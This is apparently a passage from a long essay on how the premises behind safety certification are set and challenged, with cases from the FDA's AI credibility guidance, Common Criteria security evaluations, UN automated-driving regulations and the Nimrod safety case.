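| Question of interest | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Role of the AI model | Predicts who is at risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures a sample from each batch |
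| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The company running the trial of Drug A would have to meet stricter performance criteria and tell the FDA more about its model.

The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering how they use the model. The company testing Drug A therefore couldn't call the reaction a minor hazard on the grounds that its model will identify the patients at risk, whereas Boeing relied on pilots' responses to justify a lower hazard rating. But the FDA also recommends considering how likely the harm is, which a company may underestimate.

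In the remaining steps, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. An engineer can justify a model of a stent with equations for how metal behaves, but an AI model trained on examples depends mainly on the premise that future patients will resemble the people in its data. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that the data are accurate and representative, and for testing on data the developer did not use for training or tuning. If a person will act on the model's output, the company should test how well the person and the model perform together. It should also keep checking the model while it is in use, because new data may differ from the old.

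If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, add safeguards, change the model or give up the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as the sampling of Drug B's vials. Adding evidence makes sense if it would reveal the model's errors, but is less useful if it relies on the same premise as the model, as the fatigue test selected using the stent model does.

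The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft. According to Regulatory Focus, the drug industry group PhRMA asked the agency to define "model" and to vary its approach by type of AI.

The FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents* still listed the document as a draft in June 2026. In January 2026 the agency had published ten general principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in July that the FDA's drug centre also planned guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. That month PharmaVoice found no change in FDA policy on drug companies' use of AI.

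A lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025) noted that some FDA drafts never become final, and that companies follow them anyway when they have no other guidance. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, and a company could use another method if it met the legal requirements. Under the draft, a company might not have to submit its credibility report, only keep it ready in case the FDA asked for it.

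## Premises fixed by the regulator: security products and lane-keeping cars

The makers of stents and airliners write their own premises, and the authority judges those premises. An authority can instead write the premises itself, so the company only has to show that its product works under them. This stops the company from picking a convenient value, but if the authority picks a bad one, every approved product depends on it. Governments have done this for computer security products, and a UN regulation does it for cars that steer themselves along motorways.

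### Security targets and protection profiles

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. They replaced several national schemes, including the US Orange Book. ISO published the latest edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. In the US scheme, a developer pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and a government body checks the laboratory's work.

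The developer first writes a security target, a document that describes the product and the security claims the laboratory will check. It lists the threats to be countered, the security rules of the organisation that will use the product, and premises about the product's surroundings, which the standard calls "assumptions". For example, a developer may assume that users won't write down their passwords or nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

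Under the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators take these premises as true and do not test them "in any way". The standard does not cover how the developer arrived at them. Like a safety proof, the result is conditional. If the product meets its requirements and its surroundings are as described, it counters the listed threats.

The standard limits what a developer may assume. Premises can only concern the product's surroundings, and the evaluation can expose premises that are unrealistic for that type of product. But the developer has some say over where the product ends. If there is no evidence for evaluating a bought-in component, the component counts as part of the surroundings, and the security target states that it works as intended. A firewall company could in this way make it a premise that its bought-in encryption library works, rather than having the library evaluated.

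A protection profile is a template with the same elements as a security target, but it covers a whole type of product, such as firewalls. According to *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), from the CCDB, the board that maintains the standard, the writers of a profile are typically a community of users, a government or large corporation that wants to buy such products, or the developers themselves. When a government writes the profile and a developer has to follow it, the developer no longer chooses the premises.

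### Windows 2000 in a benign environment

Microsoft (2002) announced on 29 October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate. The certification took three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business, said Windows 2000 had achieved "the highest level of security evaluation" and covered the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system.

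That level was the fourth of seven evaluation assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly evaluators check a product's claims. A product at a higher level doesn't necessarily protect its users better. At level 3, a company basically has to show that it has a systematic quality process and uses it, while at level 4 the evaluators also examine the design documents.

What Windows 2000 had to protect against depended on the profile, NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The National Security Agency (NSA) had derived it from a class of the Orange Book's 1985 edition. The profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual attempts to breach security. The NSA explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded attackers. It also listed specific premises, which are easy to compare with an invented small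 company that bought Windows 2000 and connected it to the internet:

| Premise in the profile | The small company |
|---|---|
| Competent and careful administrators manage the system. | The owner's nephew set up the computers and has since moved away. |
| Authorised users cooperate. | A bored employee tries to open the payroll files. |
| Every system it communicates with has the same management and security rules. | Staff visit websites and receive e-mail from strangers. |
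| The equipment is in a facility with controlled access. | One computer is on the reception desk. |

The third premise was false for any computer that opened a public web page.

A few days after the announcement, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro discussed the certificate on a cryptography mailing list. The NSA had described its profile as suitable for a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, advised readers to take this to mean "low", because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet. He also thought that people who worked with the Common Criteria modestly exaggerated what the existing levels achieved, because they were afraid that high assurance would look impossibly difficult.

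Shapiro's longer article became a standard link in online arguments about the Common Criteria. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed that the profile was inadequate for internet-connected systems but replied that nobody had claimed otherwise. The NSA had stated the limits in the profile's overview, where a careful buyer could find them. But a buyer who heard only about the "highest level" and "real-world scenarios" was unlikely to guess that the evaluation excluded outside networks by assumption.

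Even a careful buyer could have been confused about the users. In NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the government-appointed validators described "a relatively benign environment" but added that users were not expected to be trustworthy and might try to bypass security controls. The NSA's profile had assumed that authorised users would cooperate. (NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, runs the US certification scheme.)

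The same premises applied to other products. Microsoft pointed out that Sun's Solaris, a competing operating system, had a certificate under the same profile. Later versions of Windows were also evaluated against it, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005). The certificates gave internet users little reason to expect protection from attackers on the internet, but this does not show that they made anybody less secure or that the certified systems were worse than uncertified ones.

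### The American switch to exact conformance

Profiles were optional in 2002, and developers who didn't use one wrote their own premises. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* says companies took advantage of this, typically by having the laboratory examine only a narrow part of the product, then advertising a high assurance level without mentioning how little had been evaluated.

In 2013, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on levels and moved to profiles, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Forum Systems and Black Box are both vendors, not neutral sources, but *Evaluation Assurance Level*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, confirms the switch. *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, adds that evaluations at the higher levels were slow and expensive.

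A profile specifies how closely a security target has to follow it. Suppose a firewall profile contains the premise that the device is in a locked room. There are three possibilities:

- **Demonstrable conformance.** The developer can describe the problem differently but has to explain why its security target is at least as demanding as the profile.
- **Strict conformance.** The developer keeps the profile's premises, with two exceptions. It can drop the locked room if the firewall protects itself, for instance with a tamper-proof case. It can also add a premise, as long as the new one doesn't take over part of the product's job.
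- **Exact conformance.** The developer copies all the profile's threats and premises and adds none of its own.

The first two allow a security target to require more of the product and less of its surroundings than the profile does, but never the reverse. This is sensible because any customer whose surroundings satisfy the profile's premises will also satisfy the security target's.

NIAP requires exact conformance, which prevents a developer from adding a convenient premise. This also makes it easier for buyers to compare two certified firewalls, because both evaluations started from the same premises. A NIAP brochure (2023) lists more precise evaluations, clearer purchasing decisions and faster access to commercial products among the benefits, though NIAP is describing its own scheme.

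Exact conformance also prevents companies from relying on weaker premises, which would be safer. A company that builds a tamper-proof firewall can't drop the assumption that it will be kept in a locked room from its security target, so its certificate looks the same as one for a competitor's firewall that opens with a screwdriver. The company therefore has less reason to make its product work without that assumption.

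A fixed profile can also leave out what matters most about a product. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* explains that, under a policy NIAP updated in February 2025, a profile must include the product's "core functionality", meaning the primary purpose for which the company markets it. Without such a rule, a backup program could earn a certificate for its login screen and software updates even if nobody had checked whether it protects the backups.

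The sharpest criticism came from atsec, a testing laboratory. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), an evaluator with 30 years' experience in IT security warned that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". The evaluator suspected that some countries wanted profiles so specific that they could program laboratories like robots. The following March, atsec (2013) complained that the new profiles, like the old ones, prescribed how thoroughly to check a product without justifying that choice. Laboratories have a commercial interest in deeper evaluations, but the second complaint is hard to dismiss, because a government that chooses the premises and tests instead of the developer should also justify them.

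Developers still have some influence. Profiles now often come from technical communities of governments, vendors, laboratories and academics. A vendor can argue there for a premise that suits its product, but it has to do so in front of its competitors and customers.

### Private certifiers in the European Union

The EU has changed who issues certificates. Under its own scheme, EUCC, private certification bodies now apply the Common Criteria. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, says that national bodies in the international recognition arrangement could not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026.

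That arrangement, under which countries accept one another's certificates, requires a government body to carry out or supervise each certification. Its members therefore agreed on a procedure that lets EUCC certificates from private bodies carry the arrangement's mark if the organisations involved have a licence and somebody oversees that particular certification.

Under EUCC, an evaluation still treats the premises as true, but a private company may now have to decide whether a developer's premise is too unrealistic to accept. A protection profile written in advance leaves less to that company's judgement. But the Common Criteria don't require a security target to follow a profile, and without one the evaluation relies on the developer's own premises.

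### Two imaginary drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but may prompt the driver to take over. Any car with such a system must comply before it can use European motorways.

No car can avoid every crash, so the regulation requires the automated car to do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. It includes mathematical models of such a driver to help engineers apply this standard. Engineers can simulate a dangerous situation once with the model driving and once with the automated system. If the model avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. If the model crashes, the automated car only has to make the crash less severe.

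The models cover cases where another car cuts in, the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car in front brakes. Like the front car's braking limit in RSS, the numbers in these models both describe how people drive and help define what counts as a failure. The manufacturer chooses the RSS limit but not these numbers.

The first model handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
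2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

Suppose the model is driving at 30 m/s when a car at 20 m/s cuts in. The gap closes by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking, by about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by about 3.9 metres before the two speeds match. The model avoids a crash only if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left its zone. If the gap was 18 metres, the crash counts as unpreventable. If the model reacted half a second sooner, it would need only 16 metres, and the same crash would count as preventable.

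The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is meant to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this gap is dangerous" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, rather than only true or false. The model predicts whether the other car's path will cross its own and, if so, calculates two scores. A "proactive" score rises when the situation calls for more defensive driving, and a "critical" score rises when a crash is imminent. While the critical score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the proactive score, reaching a comfortable 4 m/s² at a score of 1. Once the critical score is above zero, it can brake at up to 6 m/s². It never brakes as hard as the first model, but it can start much earlier.

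The researchers who proposed the fuzzy model also helped to get it into the regulation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compared it with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. The simulated drivers in those three models either do nothing or brake in an emergency, whereas a defensive human driver often avoids the emergency by slowing down early. Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced how many situations count as unpreventable, and that the fuzzy model was the best of the four at classifying situations in real traffic data. The fuzzy model then went into the proposal to amend the regulation, with the aim of setting a higher safety standard.

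Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model, and they used drone recordings of everyday motorway traffic. Such recordings rarely contain the dangerous situations that the regulation uses the models to judge.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the two current models on real emergencies. The data came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their cars over two years. A search for dangerous cut-ins found 685 events, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, excluding those in which the driver was distracted, swerved instead of braking, or was never in much danger. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 because the video was poor or it was unclear when braking began, leaving 38.

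For each near-crash, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video and some radar data. They then removed the human driver's reaction, kept that driver's car at a constant speed, and had each model take over at the point where it would start braking. When neither the driver nor a model reacted, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
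| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. Its three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model reacts a fixed time after the other car leaves its zone, however abruptly that car is changing lanes. People seem to respond to urgency, as earlier research on rear-end crashes found.

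The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of them by more than two seconds. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. This extra caution can make the benchmark unfair. If a car drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, returns, and two seconds later swerves across, the fuzzy model may already have slowed down because of the drift, and so avoid a crash that no sensible human driver could have prevented. The regulation would then require more of the automated car than its stated standard.

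Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model is neither competent nor careful, while the second may be overly careful. The first model crashed in 3 of the 24 events that needed a reaction (13%), but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The comparison also favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the human avoided a crash. This probably makes little difference, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes.

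Other biases probably work in the opposite direction. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards later. The original study found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh braking, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues believe that their drivers were average or somewhat worse. A model of a competent and careful driver should therefore have reacted sooner than these drivers, but the first model usually reacted later.

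The regulation gives no source or reason for the first model's values. Olleja and colleagues found some background in a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese car manufacturers' association. Manufacturers can't change the 0.75-second reaction time for their own cars, but their trade body supplied at least part of the published explanation for it. The FAA's guidance on pilot response times also had little evidence behind it.

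### One error in every product

Suppose ten manufacturers each choose a value for the same premise, and each has a 10% chance of making a dangerous choice. On average, one of the ten products will be unsafe, and if the manufacturers choose independently, all ten are extremely unlikely to be. If a regulator chooses one value for everybody and also has a 10% chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 90% chance that no product is unsafe and a 10% chance that all ten are.

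Fixing a premise makes products safer on average only if the regulator makes fewer dangerous choices than the companies would. That is likely where companies gain from a favourable value, as they do with the reaction time of a benchmark driver. It is less likely where a company knows more than the regulator. For example, a manufacturer can measure its own brakes, while a regulator that fixed one braking performance for every automated car would be wrong about most of them. The best premises to fix are therefore facts about conditions that all the products share, such as how abruptly other drivers cut in.

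Premises shared by every company can still become outdated. The NSA's premises made sense for a computer centre in 1985, but by 2002 the internet had made them false for most buyers. If each company had written its own premises, at least one might have included the internet and advertised the fact, but with a common profile none had a reason to.

On the other hand, outsiders can test a premise that a regulator publishes. Olleja and colleagues took the values from the regulation, ran open-source versions of the models and used 38 recordings to find the first model's weakness. Nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could have done the same with the four-second response time, because it was in Boeing's internal documents. But until the UN changes the first model, a manufacturer can still use it to classify a crash as unpreventable, even if most people would have braked in time.

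## A safety case open to challenge: driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 can set the same imaginary driver for every manufacturer because it covers one task on one kind of road. A driverless shuttle in a town centre meets delivery vans, prams, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, and no regulator could choose numbers for all of them. The EU and UN rules for driverless vehicles therefore leave most premises to the manufacturer, which must justify them to an assessor that can run its own tests.

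### From a kind of situation to a test case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that need no driver, including shuttles in a defined area, vehicles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. It lists some traffic situations that every manufacturer must consider where relevant. The manufacturer works out the rest from the vehicle's operational design domain, and the manufacturer also sets the limits of that domain.

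A situation begins as a description in words, such as "a cyclist swerves out of the cycle lane in front of the shuttle", which is too vague to simulate. The manufacturer therefore gives each quantity a range, perhaps a cyclist riding at 5 to 30 km/h who swerves 5 to 40 metres ahead of the shuttle. It then picks exact values for each test, such as 22 km/h and 14 metres on a wet road. Each range is a premise that the developer chooses. If the speed range stops at 30 km/h, the shuttle can pass every test without meeting a faster cyclist.

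The regulation calls these choices "assumptions" and requires evidence for them, such as data collected during development, accident records or studies of how people drive. For dangerous situations, the values should cover whatever is reasonably foreseeable, including values that no database contains yet. Because the advice about databases is worded as "should", a manufacturer has more room to argue about it than about the duty to give evidence, which is worded as "shall".

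Databases aren't enough, because they can miss rare behaviour and go out of date. Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 cyclists, none of them faster than 40 km/h. If 3 cyclists in 10,000 actually exceed that speed, the chance of recording none is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%, so the data can't comfortably rule out that rate. At that rate, a fleet that passes 1,000 cyclists a day would meet about two of the fast ones every week. Some electric bicycles can also do 45 km/h, and old recordings would contain very few of them.

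### The numbers that the EU does fix

The regulation supplies values for the situations it lists. A manufacturer that departs from them has to document its "inherent assumptions", show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and support the new premises with data from vehicles in service. A company with no vehicles in service has no such data, so this check is weaker for a company's first product.

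One rule requires the automated vehicle to avoid hitting the vehicle in front even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. This removes the premise that caused so much trouble for RSS, an assumed limit on how hard the vehicle in front will brake. A developer who assumed a limit of 8 m/s² would still have to avoid the Porsche that can brake at 12.57 m/s².

Another rule covers vehicles that cut in. The automated vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into its lane, is more than

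v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the automated vehicle's hardest braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time its braking takes to build up. For most vehicles the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds, which is a gap of about 11 metres.

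If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and the gap rises to about 22 metres. A robotaxi therefore has to avoid a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but a shuttle with standing passengers does not. Braking harder could throw those passengers to the floor, so choosing β is partly a decision about whom to protect.

A third value, the pedestrian speed used for towns, looks low. An automated vehicle travelling there at up to 60 km/h has to avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, but the average crosswalk speed in the IEEE working group's review is 1.5 m/s, or 5.4 km/h. If a faster pedestrian makes a collision unavoidable, the vehicle may switch to reducing the harm, but only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that switching makes people safer.

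The manufacturer also chooses its overall safety target. A footnote suggests at most one death per ten million hours of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so. Mobileye's target for RSS was a hundred times stricter. Confirming even the looser figure with 95% confidence would take 100 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, about 82 years without a death.

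The manufacturer also has to show that risk does not rise compared with human driving, either overall or in any situation that matters for safety. It can't offset extra deaths among cyclists with fewer collisions between cars.

### Spot checks and simulators

The approval authority makes spot checks instead of repeating the manufacturer's whole analysis. It checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, whether the vehicle works as described, and whether the test plans cover enough. It then has tests performed on points that came up when it read the documents.

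These tests can be awkward for the manufacturer. The authority picks functions to try on a track and watches the vehicle in real traffic. It imitates faults by feeding false signals to individual components, and it tests situations such as a hard-to-detect object, a lost connection, or an absent remote operator. If a company's argument depends on a remote operator answering within ten seconds, the authority can arrange for nobody to answer. Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms that would have accompanied a real fault, and an outsider who chose the tests might have included them.

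Much of the evidence will still come from simulation, because testing a shuttle repeatedly with real cyclists in its path would be too dangerous. The manufacturer has to state its simulator's scope, show that the simulator is valid for the situation being tested, and compare its results with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

Two papers from 2026 explain why agreement between a simulator and a few physical tests is limited evidence. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls the EU's rules general and qualitative, and points out that they assess simulation models one at a time, as do the four other frameworks it reviews. A vehicle simulator, however, combines many models. Suppose a company has checked its camera model at steady speeds and its brake model on a test track. Neither check would have covered how hard braking tips the vehicle's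 nose down and changes what the camera sees.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, adds that even a perfectly realistic simulator supports a safety claim only if the company has chosen the right requirements, situations and pass criteria. A simulator that reproduces cyclists exactly at speeds up to 30 km/h gives no evidence about cyclists riding at 45 km/h.

In March 2026 the Commission amended the regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment lifted the limits on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer could have approved. A false premise about prams in a car park could therefore affect every vehicle in a production run.

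### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 has much the same content and also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under UN Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may review it under the Global Technical Regulation.

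Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Both texts keep Regulation 157's benchmark of a competent and careful human driver. A company with a new robotaxi would go through roughly five stages:

1. It shows that it has a safety management system, meaning working procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. Assessors audit the procedures.
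2. It shows that its simulators, test tracks and road trials are credible sources of evidence.
3. It submits a safety case.
4. The assessor chooses confirmatory tests and compares the results with the safety case.
5. Once the robotaxi is in service, the company monitors it and reports safety problems. UN News (2026) adds that the vehicle must carry a recorder that keeps safety-relevant data for oversight.

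The fourth stage gives the assessor most of its power to challenge a premise. Draft guidance that the European Commission proposed in April would let the assessor choose test situations based on the claims in the safety case (summarised in the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The tests could take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. If the company claims that its robotaxi will pull over when fog becomes too thick, the assessor could test it in fog thicker than the company planned for.

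The Commission also proposes that companies run tests with a range of people who resemble the expected users, not just engineers. It encourages companies to explain how they calculated the number of participants and what "underlying assumptions" they made. The proposal addresses a weakness in the FAA's guidance on response times, which relied on test pilots who knew which failure was coming.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote on Global Technical Regulation 26, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A reviewer who knows that a simulator can't represent glare, for example, can ask where the evidence about driving in low sun comes from.

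The full guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations, is still a draft. Governments had a version dated 13 November to consider, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records a plan for possible adoption in March 2027.

### Rules without a pass mark

In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told governments that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules set no single performance figure. This approach makes sense for rules that have to cover both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it lets the company set important numbers itself.

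Coverage is a good example. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages that require a company to explain how the situations it chose give "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries, and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used. Assessors look at simulation, track and road tests together, so one kind of test can fill a gap in another. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding, but it too expects the targets to vary between companies.

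A coverage figure depends heavily on how the company classifies driving situations. Suppose it distinguishes five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six types of road and ten manoeuvres, which makes 1,200 combinations. If it tests 1,140 of them, it has covered 95%. If an assessor then asks it to distinguish three levels of tyre grip as well, there are 3,600 combinations, and the same 1,140 tests of the same robotaxi cover at most 32%. The company's list of what matters is a premise about the world, and coverage can be high even when that list leaves out important factors.

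The Commission recognises part of this problem in its draft guidance. It suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills shown, the types of situation and compliance with traffic rules, and accepts that none of these is enough alone. The same batch of proposals removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes in tests of how vehicles fall back to a safe state. Companies would instead explain why they chose the situations and the total number.

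Developers may also be able to choose the human benchmark. Regulation 157 includes reference driver models with fixed values, but a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver can do, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One company might compare its robotaxi with crash statistics, and another with a simulated driver whose reaction time it chose. An assessor could reject a simulated driver that reacts too slowly, but would have to justify a better one itself.

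Assessors may also find gaps in their own instructions. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. In a separate paper, the UK and its vehicle approval agency considered approving a driving system on its own, before it is fitted to a particular vehicle. This would spare suppliers repeated reviews, but the UK and the agency warned that companies might withhold information from each other. For example, the supplier's argument might rely on a premise about the vehicle's braking when only the vehicle manufacturer has the measurements.

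Driving systems that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions make the assessor's job harder still. Japan said in October that it is hard to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. When a system has separate components, an assessor can at least ask which one relies on a given premise.

Monitoring after approval should catch some bad premises if the company tracks the right measurements. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so companies can also track signs of danger such as following too closely. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Commission study that tested such measures on American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the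 time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures are useful, but a company that relied on either alone would miss some dangerous situations and raise false alarms about safe ones.

### Three other regimes

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, takes the same approach in more detail. Its main author was Philip Koopman, who had examined the RSS bounds. The standard gives long lists of things that a safety case must either address or explain leaving out. These help when a developer's own list is too short, because a company that forgot about tyre grip may find it in the standard. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test.

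UL 4600 also calls for companies to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in a safety case. Suppose a claim relies on the premise that the vehicle misjudges a cyclist's speed by more than 5 km/h at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the company records three such errors in 10,000 encounters, it knows that part of its argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

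The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on honesty. It calls for safety principles that require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes a named company responsible for how each vehicle drives. The company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. This discourages a company from hiding a doubtful premise, but does little about one that the company sincerely believes. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

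American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before sale, although it can investigate defects and order recalls. A company may write a safety case, but no federal assessor has to accept it before the vehicle goes on the road.

Congress has considered changing this several times. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 but the Senate never did, would have required developers to send NHTSA a document on how they were addressing safety, but barred the agency from making deployment depend on reviewing it. House members proposed a new version in early 2026 that called for manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Its effect would depend on who reads the safety case and whether they can reject it.

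The UN text may influence American rules too. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, once a global technical regulation is adopted, each country in the agreement is expected to start the process of incorporating some or all of it, or to explain in writing why it can't. In July NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving. The new version may include a chapter on safety cases, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

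### The Nimrod and the wish to be right

A safety case can fail badly even when several organisations have worked on it. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2002 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. The whole exercise relied on an unwritten premise that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30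 years. Haddon-Cave traced the failure to this widespread belief.

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that an engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases lead to fewer accidents than other kinds of regulation.

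The shuttle's assumption that cyclists ride no faster than 40 km/h illustrates the criticism. An engineer asked to support it might look through the recordings, find nobody faster and stop, while one asked to disprove it might look for faster cyclists by watching delivery riders outside a takeaway at dinner time.

People who work with safety cases knew of the danger. Tim Kelly, a leading British researcher on the subject, had described several bad kinds in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). One was the "apologetic" safety case, which explains why a system is acceptable despite an obvious flaw that the company ought to fix. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside consultants, so that the people running the aircraft would use them.

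In a later reply, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby advise people writing a safety case to search hard for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or an argument might be wrong, and to record in the document each one and how they resolved it. One defeater for the 40 km/h limit would be that delivery riders use fast electric bicycles. A reviewer can then see which doubts the company considered and, more usefully, notice one that is missing.

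This answers Leveson's point about method fairly well, because a safety case can include a determined attempt to show that the system is unsafe. It is less convincing about motive, because the company that wants the product approved still employs the people who look for defeaters. An assessor with the right to choose tests doesn't share that motive, so the confirmatory tests in the UN rules matter more than the format of the safety case. But QinetiQ was meant to be independent too, so the right to challenge a premise achieves little unless the assessor has the time, skill and inclination to use it.

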